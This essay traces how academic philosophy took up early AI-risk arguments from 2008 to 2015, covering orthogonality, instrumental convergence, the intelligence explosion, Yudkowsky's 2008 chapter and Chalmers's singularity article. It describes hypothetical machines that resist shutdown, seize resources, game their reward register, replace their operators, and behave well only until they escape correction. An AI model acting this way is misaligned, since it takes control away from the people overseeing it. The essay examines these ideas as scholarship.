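# How academic philosophy received the early arguments for AI risk, 2008–2015

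## The theses, and philosophy of AI in 2008

Between 2008 and 2015, a handful of arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) entered academic philosophy. Their authors had until then worked mostly on web forums, in independent institutes and at technical workshops. The arguments concern superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. They are meant to show that such a machine could be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

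The early arguments for AI risk rest mainly on four claims. The first is that a machine can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. The second is that almost any goal will give the machine reason to keep itself running and gather resources. The third is that machine intelligence may rise very fast once machines design machines, and the fourth is that human values are hard to write down correctly. The claims have separate origins, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

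### The four claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and one of his examples is a machine whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi forever. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A procedure that searches for good plans can search for ways to calculate pi as readily as for ways to cure malaria, and nothing in the search gives it a reason to switch goals. The thesis is about what is possible, and leaves open how likely anyone is to build the pi machine. Bostrom adds in a footnote that engineers might still find it hard to install the goal they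 want.

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation and resources. Bostrom named this thesis too, but he credits the groundwork to the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) starts with a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop them, even if chess is its only goal. Extra energy and computing power would help it play, and nothing in a goal solely about chess counts against taking them from somebody else. Omohundro called such tendencies basic AI drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

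Omohundro set out his full argument in a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that can alter its own software has reason to improve it, because a better algorithm benefits the system for the whole of its future. A botched change that altered its goals would last just as long, so the system also has reason to study itself closely and spell out its goals before changing anything. Goals can conflict, and to weigh them he used the utility function from economics, a rule U that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. A rational agent then picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, the sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P is the agent's own estimate of probability.

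Omohundro argued that a machine would end up like that because agents who reason otherwise can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. No utility function can represent these preferences, since U(Memphis) would have to be greater than itself. A self-improving system would look for such faults in its own design and remove them. It would then protect its utility function from changes, because a book-loving agent reprogrammed to burn books would work against everything it had cared about. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might change its utility function if the function refers to its own contents, if it is so large that deleting unused parts saves storage, or if visibly adopting a preference for retaliation would deter rivals. He credited the last case to the researcher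 Carl Shulman.

The weak step in the argument is from "could be exploited" to "will repair itself". Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by having incoherent beliefs if it expects to meet no clever bookmakers or refuses to bet. But the chess robot's case for staying switched on doesn't depend on the theorem, only on the robot having a goal that lies in the future and being able to work out that shutdown would defeat it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that his nine-year-old nephew followed this easily, while at some of his earlier lectures audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed at him.

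The idea of an intelligence explosion is four decades older. Irving John Good was a British mathematician with research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than humans can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He opened the article by claiming that human survival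 depends on building one early. Most of the article, however, is about a theory of how brains store and recall meaning.

Good did see the danger. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk by the blogger lukeprog (2012), quotes him writing in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 Good replied to the suggestion that people could always cut the power. He said the machine could choose its own operators, see that they were well paid and later replace them with robots.

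The 1965 argument implies no particular speed for the intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes it from a second argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the new machines. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years. Physical limits would stop the series before speed became infinite, though perhaps only at speeds far above human speed. Writers in this literature often call the intelligence explosion and its consequences "the singularity", but some use that word for any technological change too fast to predict.

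The last of the four claims is that human values are complex and easily mis-specified, so a goal that captures only part of them can lead to disaster even if its author meant well. lukeprog traces the idea to Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*, in which robots have a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They carry it out by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing people who resist. In a smaller example from Omohundro's talk, a chess robot counts its wins in an internal register. If a programmer tells it to make that number as large as possible, it has a reason to stop playing and just raise the number. Omohundro thought the cure was to write the goal in terms of what one wants to happen in the world. Williamson's directive was already written that way, but it failed because safety is only one of the things people want.

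None of the four claims is very alarming alone. A machine that calculated pi and had no reason to gather resources would be harmless, and one that sought resources but was no cleverer than its owners would be a nuisance they could unplug. A case for catastrophe needs several of the claims together, so critics could choose which one to dispute.

### An agent that knows cruelty is wrong

The orthogonality thesis is closely related to a question that philosophers had debated for centuries without machines in mind. Could a highly intelligent agent know that cruelty is wrong and not care? Such an agent would understand the facts about suffering and could write a good essay on why cruelty is wrong, but none of this would move it. The human version is a familiar figure in ethics, the "amoralist", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as apparently rational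 and strong-willed yet utterly indifferent to the moral judgments he or she seems to make. Four positions bear on whether an agent could be this indifferent to what it knows is wrong.

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. Sayre-McCord's *Realism, Moral* (2013) defines it more modestly, as the view that people who make moral judgments are claiming to report facts and that some of these reports are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) likewise treats independence from human thought as an extra condition that only some accounts include. Realism matters to the case of the imagined agent because the agent can know that cruelty is wrong only if it is a fact that cruelty is wrong. Realists disagree about whether this knowledge would also make the agent care.

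According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Humeans can therefore explain an agent that judges an act wrong and stays unmoved by saying that it has the belief but lacks the desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Humeanism the dominant view and counts realists such as Michael Smith and Peter Railton among its supporters. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and others reject it because they think a moral belief can move a person by itself, or can produce the desire that does. They look for a fault in the unmoved agent's thinking, and if the agent is a machine, greater intelligence might correct that fault.

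Moral internalism, as Bromwich (2013) formulates it, holds that if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, then necessarily I will be motivated to do it. If an agent says "cruelty is wrong" but seems not to care, an internalist has to say that it is only mouthing the words or that it cares at least a little. Externalists deny the necessary connection between judgment and motive, and so accept that amoralists are possible (*Motivação moral*, 2022). Internalists do not usually say how strong the motive must be, and almost no contemporary philosopher thinks it ordinarily overrides every other. Internalism therefore allows for an agent that is weakly motivated to avoid cruelty but is cruel anyway.

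These views constrain one another because three plausible claims are inconsistent: that moral judgments are beliefs, that they necessarily motivate, and that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that externalists reject the second claim and anti-Humeans reject the third. Noncognitivists reject the first, since they think that judging cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude against it.

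Kantian rationalism, the view that any fully rational agent is committed to moral requirements by its rationality alone, offers the most hope to anyone worried about machines. On this view, an agent indifferent to morality is irrational, however well it plans. If intelligence brought this kind of rationality, a superintelligence would be moral too. Bostrom defined intelligence as means-ends skill partly to keep this question separate, since a machine might plan superbly without being fully rational in Kant's sense. He also argued that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, because a moral belief might motivate by itself and still be outweighed by a stronger standing desire. An opponent of the thesis therefore has to show both that high intelligence brings the right moral beliefs and that those beliefs outweigh competing desires.

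### What philosophers of AI were arguing about

Philosophers of AI in 2008 were mostly arguing about questions other than risk. In his *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue drawn from a conference he had organised on the philosophy of AI, Vincent Müller reduces the classical debates to two questions: can machines think, and can a machine do some particular thing? John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the best-known contribution to the first. A man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols and produces answers that could pass for a native speaker's. Because he still understands no Chinese, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill does not consist in applying rules to symbols, so programs built on such rules would never match it. John Haugeland gave that style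 of programming its lasting name, "good old-fashioned AI". J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond anything a computing machine can do.

Much of the philosophy of AI was really about the human mind. In *New developments in the philosophy of AI* (2016), Müller describes the older picture, in which cognitive science discovered how natural minds work and AI tested the findings by building artificial ones. Researchers in both fields assumed that thinking is computation, which any suitable machine could carry out. Philosophers had developed this assumption.

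Searle's objection barely affects the four claims. A chess robot that resists being switched off causes just as much trouble if it understands nothing, and Omohundro said he did not care whether a system ran on neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, so long as it acted to reach a goal. Dreyfus's scepticism is more relevant, because if the methods of AI cannot produce general competence, they will not produce a superintelligence to fear.

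Machine ethics, the study of how to make machines follow ethical principles, was just taking shape. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had published on the morality of artificial agents in 2004, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* was about to appear. Chalmers cites both works in a footnote on how to constrain the values of AI systems. The roboticist Ron Arkin spoke about the ethics of military robots at the same Memphis conference as Omohundro, and remarked that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro used the remark to introduce his example of a dangerous chess robot.

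Chalmers wrote in 2010 that academic philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had shown little interest in the singularity. The discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. He listed the academic exceptions in a footnote: Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on superintelligent machines in 1999 and 2000. Müller, writing in February 2015, still called academic discussion of AI's very large-scale effects "relatively new". In lukeprog's timeline, which stops at 1993, the main entries belong to novelists, mathematicians, engineers and computer scientists, and academic philosophers appear only in the cross-references. All three writers wanted the subject taken seriously, so they had some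 motive to exaggerate its neglect, although Chalmers did look for exceptions and found very few.

### Ways into print

How much a publication reveals about a discipline's opinion depends on how it got into print. In double-blind review, specialists assess a submission without knowing who wrote it, and the author does not learn who they are. Acceptance means that these specialists found the work competent and worth publishing without being swayed by a famous name, though they may still have thought it wrong.

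For an invited paper, an editor or conference organiser picks the author first, so the invitation is evidence of that person's interest and often of the author's existing reputation. Invited papers may still be refereed. Müller described the papers in his 2012 issue as invited, yet Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees in his own paper there. For an edited book, the editors choose the theme and usually the contributors. Review of the chapters ranges from outside refereeing to a friendly reading by the editors, who may share the author's views.

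A commentary is a short reply to a longer "target article", and journals commonly solicit several at once. Reviewers tend to ask less of a commentary, and it may have little to do with its target. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers observed that some commentaries on his article engaged it in detail while others took the topic in different directions. Many commentaries are hostile, so a commentary is very weak evidence of approval, but it is better evidence that somebody in the field thought a claim worth answering.

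Neither founding text appeared in a philosophy journal. Good's article came out in *Advances in Computers*, a computing series. Omohundro's ten-page paper was in the proceedings of the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, a meeting of researchers who wanted to build machines with broad, human-like abilities.

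## The AI chapter in Global Catastrophic Risks, 2008

In July 2008, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book for the educated general reader edited by Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, an astrobiologist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. It included some of the same worries that had appeared in conference proceedings on artificial general intelligence, which few philosophers would have read. The project dated from a visit Cirkovic made to Oxford in 2004. The book's 22 chapters, by 25 authors, mostly cover other dangers, including supervolcanoes, asteroids, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and lasting totalitarian rule. The editors did not set a precise threshold for a global catastrophe, but a disaster that killed 10,000 people would be too small to count and one that killed 10 million would be large enough. They treated existential risks as an especially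 severe subset.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) runs from page 308 to page 345, between the chapter on pandemics and one by the physicist Frank Wilczek on whether particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute and held no academic post. He also wrote the book's chapter on cognitive biases, making him the only contributor besides Cirkovic with two chapters. "Friendly AI" is his name for advanced AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humans.

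The editors do not explain how they chose their authors, but they mention asking contributors to consider how each risk might change over time, so they were commissioning work to a plan. Yudkowsky was not the only contributor from outside the universities. Richard Posner was a federal judge and Peter Taylor came from the Lloyd's insurance market, but both had professional standing in their fields, and Yudkowsky had little. The editors most likely chose him because there was hardly anyone else to ask. Chalmers later named a few academics who had taken the singularity seriously, and of these, Bostrom was editing the book and Robin Hanson was writing its chapter on social collapse.

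It is hard to tell how strictly anyone checked the chapters. The acknowledgements thank the physicist Cosma Shalizi for a close critical reading of a full draft and name no outside referees. *Nature* called the book a mine of "peer-reviewed information", a line that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford used to advertise it.

The book's editors and foreword writer were cautious about AI. Bostrom and Cirkovic write in their introduction that AI is not an imminent risk and is a more controversial cause for concern than pandemics, but that it may be humanity's main challenge in the long run. Martin Rees, the cosmologist who wrote the foreword, mentions superintelligent machines and asks readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar". James Hughes discusses the singularity under the heading of "techno-millennialism" in a chapter on apocalyptic belief, eleven chapters before Yudkowsky's.

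### The argument

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that people decide too early that they understand AI, because the word "intelligence" makes them imagine a person. He illustrates this with the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive, and treated her attractiveness as a fact about her that any onlooker would notice. Yudkowsky also cites an experiment in which people who consciously believed that an AI was unlike a human still pictured it acting like one.

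Yudkowsky's remedy for anthropomorphism is to consider how many kinds of mind are possible. On a map of all possible minds, every human fits inside a tiny circle, all biological life fits inside a slightly larger one, and the rest is unexplored. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Any general claim about what AIs will want, whether it predicts robot armies or a cure for cancer, is therefore suspect, because it would have to hold across this whole range of minds.

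In his view, the job is to pick out one safe design and know why it is safe, which doesn't require predicting how every possible AI would behave. By a standard result in computer science, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will even multiply correctly, yet engineers make chips that multiply by choosing designs they understand. A civil engineer can likewise promise that a bridge will bear 30 tons without making claims about all bridges. Whether the first powerful AI is likely to be unsafe is a separate question. The map of possible designs can't answer it, because nobody will choose a design at random. Designers will be aiming at something people want, so the argument must include a reason to expect them to miss.

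Yudkowsky distinguishes what a machine could do from what it would do. He calls inferring the second from the first the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone argues that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. The argument leaves out the premise that the machine would want to bake them. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake among optimists who say we should build AI because it could save millions of lives and pessimists who say we shouldn't because it could wipe us out.

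Yudkowsky prefers the term "optimization process" to "intelligence", meaning a system that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. If a friend drives you to the airport in a strange city, you can't predict the turns, but you can predict where you will end up. A more powerful optimizer is better at reaching its target, but that doesn't make it choose a target that suits anyone else.

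Yudkowsky finds the cheesecake fallacy again in a common objection to Friendly AI, that any sufficiently powerful machine will rewrite its own code and remove the constraints its makers put there. He replies that the machine could do this but would need a motive. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, for example, because he now prefers that people not die. Omohundro's book-loving agent protects its goals for the same reason, but Yudkowsky sees this as grounds for hope, because the right goals, once installed, might last.

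Designers can still fail in two ways. One is to choose the wrong goal, which Yudkowsky calls philosophical failure. His example is communism, whose first advocates, he says, honestly expected it to make workers better off. A machine they built to bring about communism could not have changed course when the results came in, because they would have given it the means and left out the end. A machine taught to reason from evidence can find out that the Earth goes round the Sun even if its programmers believe the opposite. It can correct their politics in the same way only if they tell it what those politics were meant to achieve. Telling it the purpose is good advice, but the difficulty then lies in choosing that purpose. In his telling, the communists wanted people to be happy, and happiness is the goal that goes wrong in his other example.

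That example illustrates technical failure, in which the code does something other than what its authors expected. Bill Hibbard had proposed in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2001) that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what the machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky answers with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It learned from 100 photographs and then sorted 100 new ones perfectly, but at the Pentagon it did no better than chance. All the tank pictures came from cloudy days and all the empty forest from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. (He admits in a note that the story may be apocryphal.)

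A machine trained on smiling people might similarly accept a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile, and a superintelligence might fill the galaxy with such drawings. Tests would not expose the fault, because the machine could get smiles only by pleasing people while it was weak. It would start making the drawings itself once it was too clever for its makers to correct.

Hibbard read a draft and replied in 2006. By Yudkowsky's summary, he denied that the tank story applied to reinforcement learning in general. He recommended a two-layer system in which people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would train its choice of actions. This answers part of the objection, since people would presumably not agree that a drawing was happy. But it works only while the machine cannot control people's agreement, and elsewhere in the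 chapter Yudkowsky warns against relying on any "reward button" that a smarter machine could seize.

Much then depends on how fast the machine surpasses its makers. Yudkowsky takes over Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and adds an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The reaction's growth depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi ran his reactor at *k* = 1.0006. Each generation of neutrons lasted about a tenth of a second, so the reaction went through 1,200 generations in two minutes and roughly doubled (1.0006^1,200 ≈ 2). This was manageable only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The physicists had added layers of uranium and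 graphite at a steady rate, but the pile could sustain a reaction only after the 57th layer.

For a machine that improves itself, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. Its progress would gradually stop if *k* were 0.9994 and run away if *k* were 1.0006, but the researchers might notice nothing special about the small step between the two.

The analogy shows that steady work can have a sudden result, and that the slow pace of AI research is little guide to how fast a finished AI would develop. But it gives no reason to think that *k* for minds would ever exceed 1, or stay above it. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, an explosion might stop soon after it began. Yudkowsky also argues that steady natural selection on our ancestors' brains led to a sudden leap, from caves to skyscrapers. Even so, only one of his three reasons for assuming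 large jumps is that he thinks them probable. The others are that the assumption is cautious and that it discourages people from building AI without understanding it.

Yudkowsky argues that a fast machine would not have to wait for slow human hands. A mind running a million times as fast as a brain, which is physically possible, would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It might work out how proteins fold, email orders for DNA to a commercial laboratory and persuade somebody to mix the contents of the vials they received. The mixture would form a crude molecular machine, which could build better ones. The whole process might take about a week. Yudkowsky grants that this is only a plan he happened to think of, and that a cleverer mind might find a quicker one. A machine that could rearrange matter on a large scale would be fatal to humans even if it were not hostile, because "you are made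 out of atoms that it can use for something else".

Yudkowsky concludes that researchers have to solve the problem of Friendly AI before anyone builds general AI. He thinks cheaper computing makes this harder, because it lets people build powerful systems with less understanding of how they work. He does not call for restricting supercomputers, because he doubts this would help and is sure it would provoke the whole field.

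### How much of the later case is there

Yudkowsky presents the intelligence explosion in full and credits Good. He also presents the substance of the orthogonality thesis, but he doesn't name it and gives it little philosophical defence. A Kantian rationalist could accept everything he says about cheesecakes and still expect a fully rational machine to be moral. He doesn't answer this objection in his sections on motive, though Bostrom gives several answers in his 2012 article. Bostrom and Cirkovic come nearer to the later wording in their introduction, summarising the chapter as saying that a superintelligence could manipulate the world to achieve its goals, "whatever those goals might be".

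The chapter contains only parts of the instrumental convergence thesis. Yudkowsky describes a machine that keeps its goals, looks for fast ways to act on the world and uses whatever atoms are at hand, but he does not combine these points into a general claim about what agents with different goals have in common. He had less to build on than the publication date suggests, because the draft he put online (Yudkowsky 2006) is dated 31 August 2006, well before Omohundro's paper. He also gives two vivid examples of a goal going wrong, but no general account of why human values should be so hard to specify.

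### Reviews and citations

Reviewers liked the book but said almost nothing about its argument on AI. Seth Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University, discussed every chapter in a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*. Baum (2009) gives the AI chapter one sentence, in which he says that AI is very difficult to assess but might eventually destroy us or, if it is "Friendly", protect us from all the other catastrophes. He adds that he is particularly glad to see "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology included, because they lack strong institutional research support. He was approving of the topic, and although he thought some chapters clearly more authoritative than others, he did not name them.

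The journal *Disaster Prevention and Management* published a shorter review, also titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in 2009. The reviewer described the whole book as "risk assessment meets science fiction" and singled out Yudkowsky's other chapter for praise as a clear overview of why people underestimate risks. The reviewer included "hostile artificial intelligence run amok" in a list of very unlikely hazards, next to an invasion by space aliens, then discussed the aliens further, giving three conditions for an interstellar war, but did not mention AI again.

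Among philosophers, the most visible early user of the chapter was Bostrom himself. In an essay on the future of humanity, Bostrom (2009) writes that the actions of superintelligent machines could determine whether humanity has a future and what it is like, and cites "Yudkowsky 2007". This is probably the chapter before publication, since the copy on Yudkowsky's website (2007) has a copyright notice for that year. Bostrom cites it as work on the subject but does not discuss its argument.

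Bostrom makes fuller use of the chapter in his 2012 article on the orthogonality thesis. He quotes the passage about the bug-eyed monster at length to show how easily people project human motives onto other creatures. He relies on other sources for the harder steps, citing Omohundro on convergent goals and a 2011 paper by Yudkowsky on the problem of giving a machine the values one wants. The chapter may still have influenced the article more than the one quotation suggests. A few lines before it, Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space of all possible minds in which humans form a small, tight cluster, and remarks that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours there. Yudkowsky had described nearly the same space in the chapter, and had made much the same point about Einstein and the village idiot.

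Bostrom's citations are weak evidence of wider interest because he co-edited the book. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also cite the chapter in the main AI textbook, but that book was written for computer scientists. The record for *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy, dates only from December 2020. Philosophers may have read the chapter long before someone made the entry, but the late date hardly suggests that they were debating it much.

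On this evidence, writers mainly cited the chapter for the existence of the problem or quoted it for its best illustration. The only detailed criticism of its reasoning in this record is by Hibbard, who wrote before the book was published and had his own proposal to defend. Yudkowsky reused the 2008 chapter's opening lines in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a chapter in a volume whose editors printed commentaries alongside the contributions.

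## Chalmers's singularity article and its 26 commentaries, 2010–2012

David Chalmers presented one of the four early claims about AI risk, the intelligence explosion, to philosophers. He was already famous for his work on consciousness when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published his 59-page article on the singularity in 2010. In 2012 the journal published 26 commentaries on the article and his reply.

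In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers recalls that he first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The idea felt like his own, though he suspects he got it from somebody else. He argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996, and an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led to the article. Earlier discussion had often been informal, and he wanted to make the argument more rigorous and bring it to academic philosophers and scientists, who he thought might have a lot to contribute.

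Chalmers credits Uziel Awret with putting the special issues together but does not describe how the journal found its commentators. Some already knew the argument well, including Drew McDermott, Marcus Hutter and Carl Shulman, who had given Chalmers comments on the original article. The commentaries are therefore better evidence of what people interested in the argument thought of it than of what philosophers in general thought.

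### From AI to AI++

In the 2010 article, Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is one at least as far beyond that human as he or she is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Barring what Chalmers calls defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
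3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will exist before too long if there are no defeaters. He calls the argument's three premises equivalence, extension and amplification. He hoped that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Earlier writers had generally expected faster progress. In a 1996 essay that he later disowned, Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades but gave it better than even odds by 2100. Igor Aleksander objected in his commentary that existing AI was a long way from human intelligence. Because his timetable was so long, Chalmers could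 answer that this counted against AI within years, perhaps within decades, but hardly within centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, as when people decide that building AI+ is a bad idea or the machines don't want successors. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made his conclusion nearly trivial. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. But when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block the research, they generally agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first.

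Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, a computer simulation of the brain's internal processes. If the brain is a machine, and people can eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, the result will be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He avoids Searle's objection to thinking machines by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

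Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Brain emulation alone isn't enough, because simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent. But programmers can improve almost any program, and they can refine a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers expected that if AI was possible, people would find at least one extendible method of creating it.

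### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise is Good's argument set out as a proof by induction. It depends on Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best machine they can design scores 110, making it 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, the best machine that this one can design will be 10 per cent better than the best humans could design, so it will score 121. The next will score 133.1, and the *n*th machine will score 100 × 1.1^*n*. Chalmers suggests that AI++ might require something like 100 times human intelligence, a level that the 49th machine would be the first to pass.

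Chalmers himself gives a case of diminishing returns, in which each gain is half the one before, such as 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on. From a starting score of 100, the machines then score 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. Every machine is better than its maker, but none ever scores more than about 121.4, so the sequence reaches AI+ but never AI++.

Diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling. If the first gain were 10 per cent, and the next ones were half of that, a third of it, a quarter of it and so on, the scores would eventually pass any number, but they would take about 620 generations just to double. So it matters a great deal how quickly the returns diminish.

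The thesis also leaves out how long each generation takes. If every machine needed two years to design the next, the 49 generations would last 98 years, which is long for "within decades". Chalmers fills the gap by assuming that later machines will run on much faster hardware. If each machine ran twice as fast as the last, all 49 generations would fit into four years.

Chalmers said his argument did not need the thesis in its full strength. The thesis only has to be true of some type of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations to reach AI++. The argument also doesn't have to be about intelligence, which many people doubt is a single measurable thing. It might be about programming ability instead, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. Programming ability would also have to be linked to the capacities people care about, and Chalmers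 thought such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He answered that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of well over 10 per cent. As evidence, he said that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He also expected designers to leap to promising regions of the space of possible minds, as well as improving existing designs step by step. These arguments are a thin defence of a premise that the whole explosion depends on.

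Later in the article, Chalmers discusses what values to give machines, and whether Kant was right that reason brings morality with it. He recommends going slowly, for example by studying early systems in simulated worlds and making them averse to creating successors. Finally, he considers uploading, the transfer of a person's brain processes to a computer, and asks whether the person would survive it.

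### Who wrote the commentaries

The 26 commentaries had 28 authors. Chalmers lists nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, one person each from eight other fields including physics, psychiatry and economics, two writers, and Shulman, who worked at the Singularity Institute. He counts about four articles as wholeheartedly supporting the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven as leaning that way or at least discussing the possibility sympathetically, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholly sceptical. The names he gives cover only 25 articles because he leaves out the philosopher Richard Brown.

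None of the four wholehearted supporters was a philosopher. They were the AI researchers Hutter, Kurzweil and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought the laws of physics made a singularity inevitable. Five of the nine philosophers were sympathetic: Nick Bostrom, Joseph Corabi, Barry Dainton, Susan Schneider and Eric Steinhart. Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz were mildly sceptical, and Selmer Bringsjord was wholly sceptical. The ninth philosopher was Brown.

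Most of the philosophers were thus sympathetic, but only Bostrom, writing with Shulman, focused on whether there would be a singularity. Steinhart wrote about links with theology, and Corabi, Schneider and Dainton wrote about personal identity. Corabi and Schneider objected, for instance, that someone uploaded from Australia to the United States would jump from one place to the other without crossing the space between, which objects don't do. Chalmers replied that universities can move this way, giving the example of Yale, which once moved to New Haven and could have done so the moment somebody issued a decree.

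About twelve of the symposium's articles focused on whether AI or a singularity would happen. The rest covered consciousness, identity, science fiction and the character of future minds. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan argued that human minds have a built-in commitment to dividing the world into subject and object, and that a machine without our biological heritage might overcome it. Chalmers remarked that these advanced beings seemed to share Shanahan's own Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views, and that by the same reasoning AI++ systems would certainly be dualists, as Chalmers is.

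### Objections and replies

Chalmers found that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail. Susan Greenfield suspected that AI would lack understanding, Francis Heylighen that it would lack a body, and Chris Nunn that it would lack a culture. In Chalmers's view, these objections did not undermine his premises, because anyone who equates intelligence with understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument, and engineers can give a machine a body and company.

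Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, which sorts machines into classes by the problems they can solve given unlimited time. Ordinary computers are in the class of Turing machines. Theorists can describe a higher class of machines that would solve problems no Turing machine can. Bringsjord claimed that a machine in the Turing class can never create one in the higher class, so ordinary AI cannot lead to AI++. He also put humans in the higher class, which would make even human-level AI impossible.

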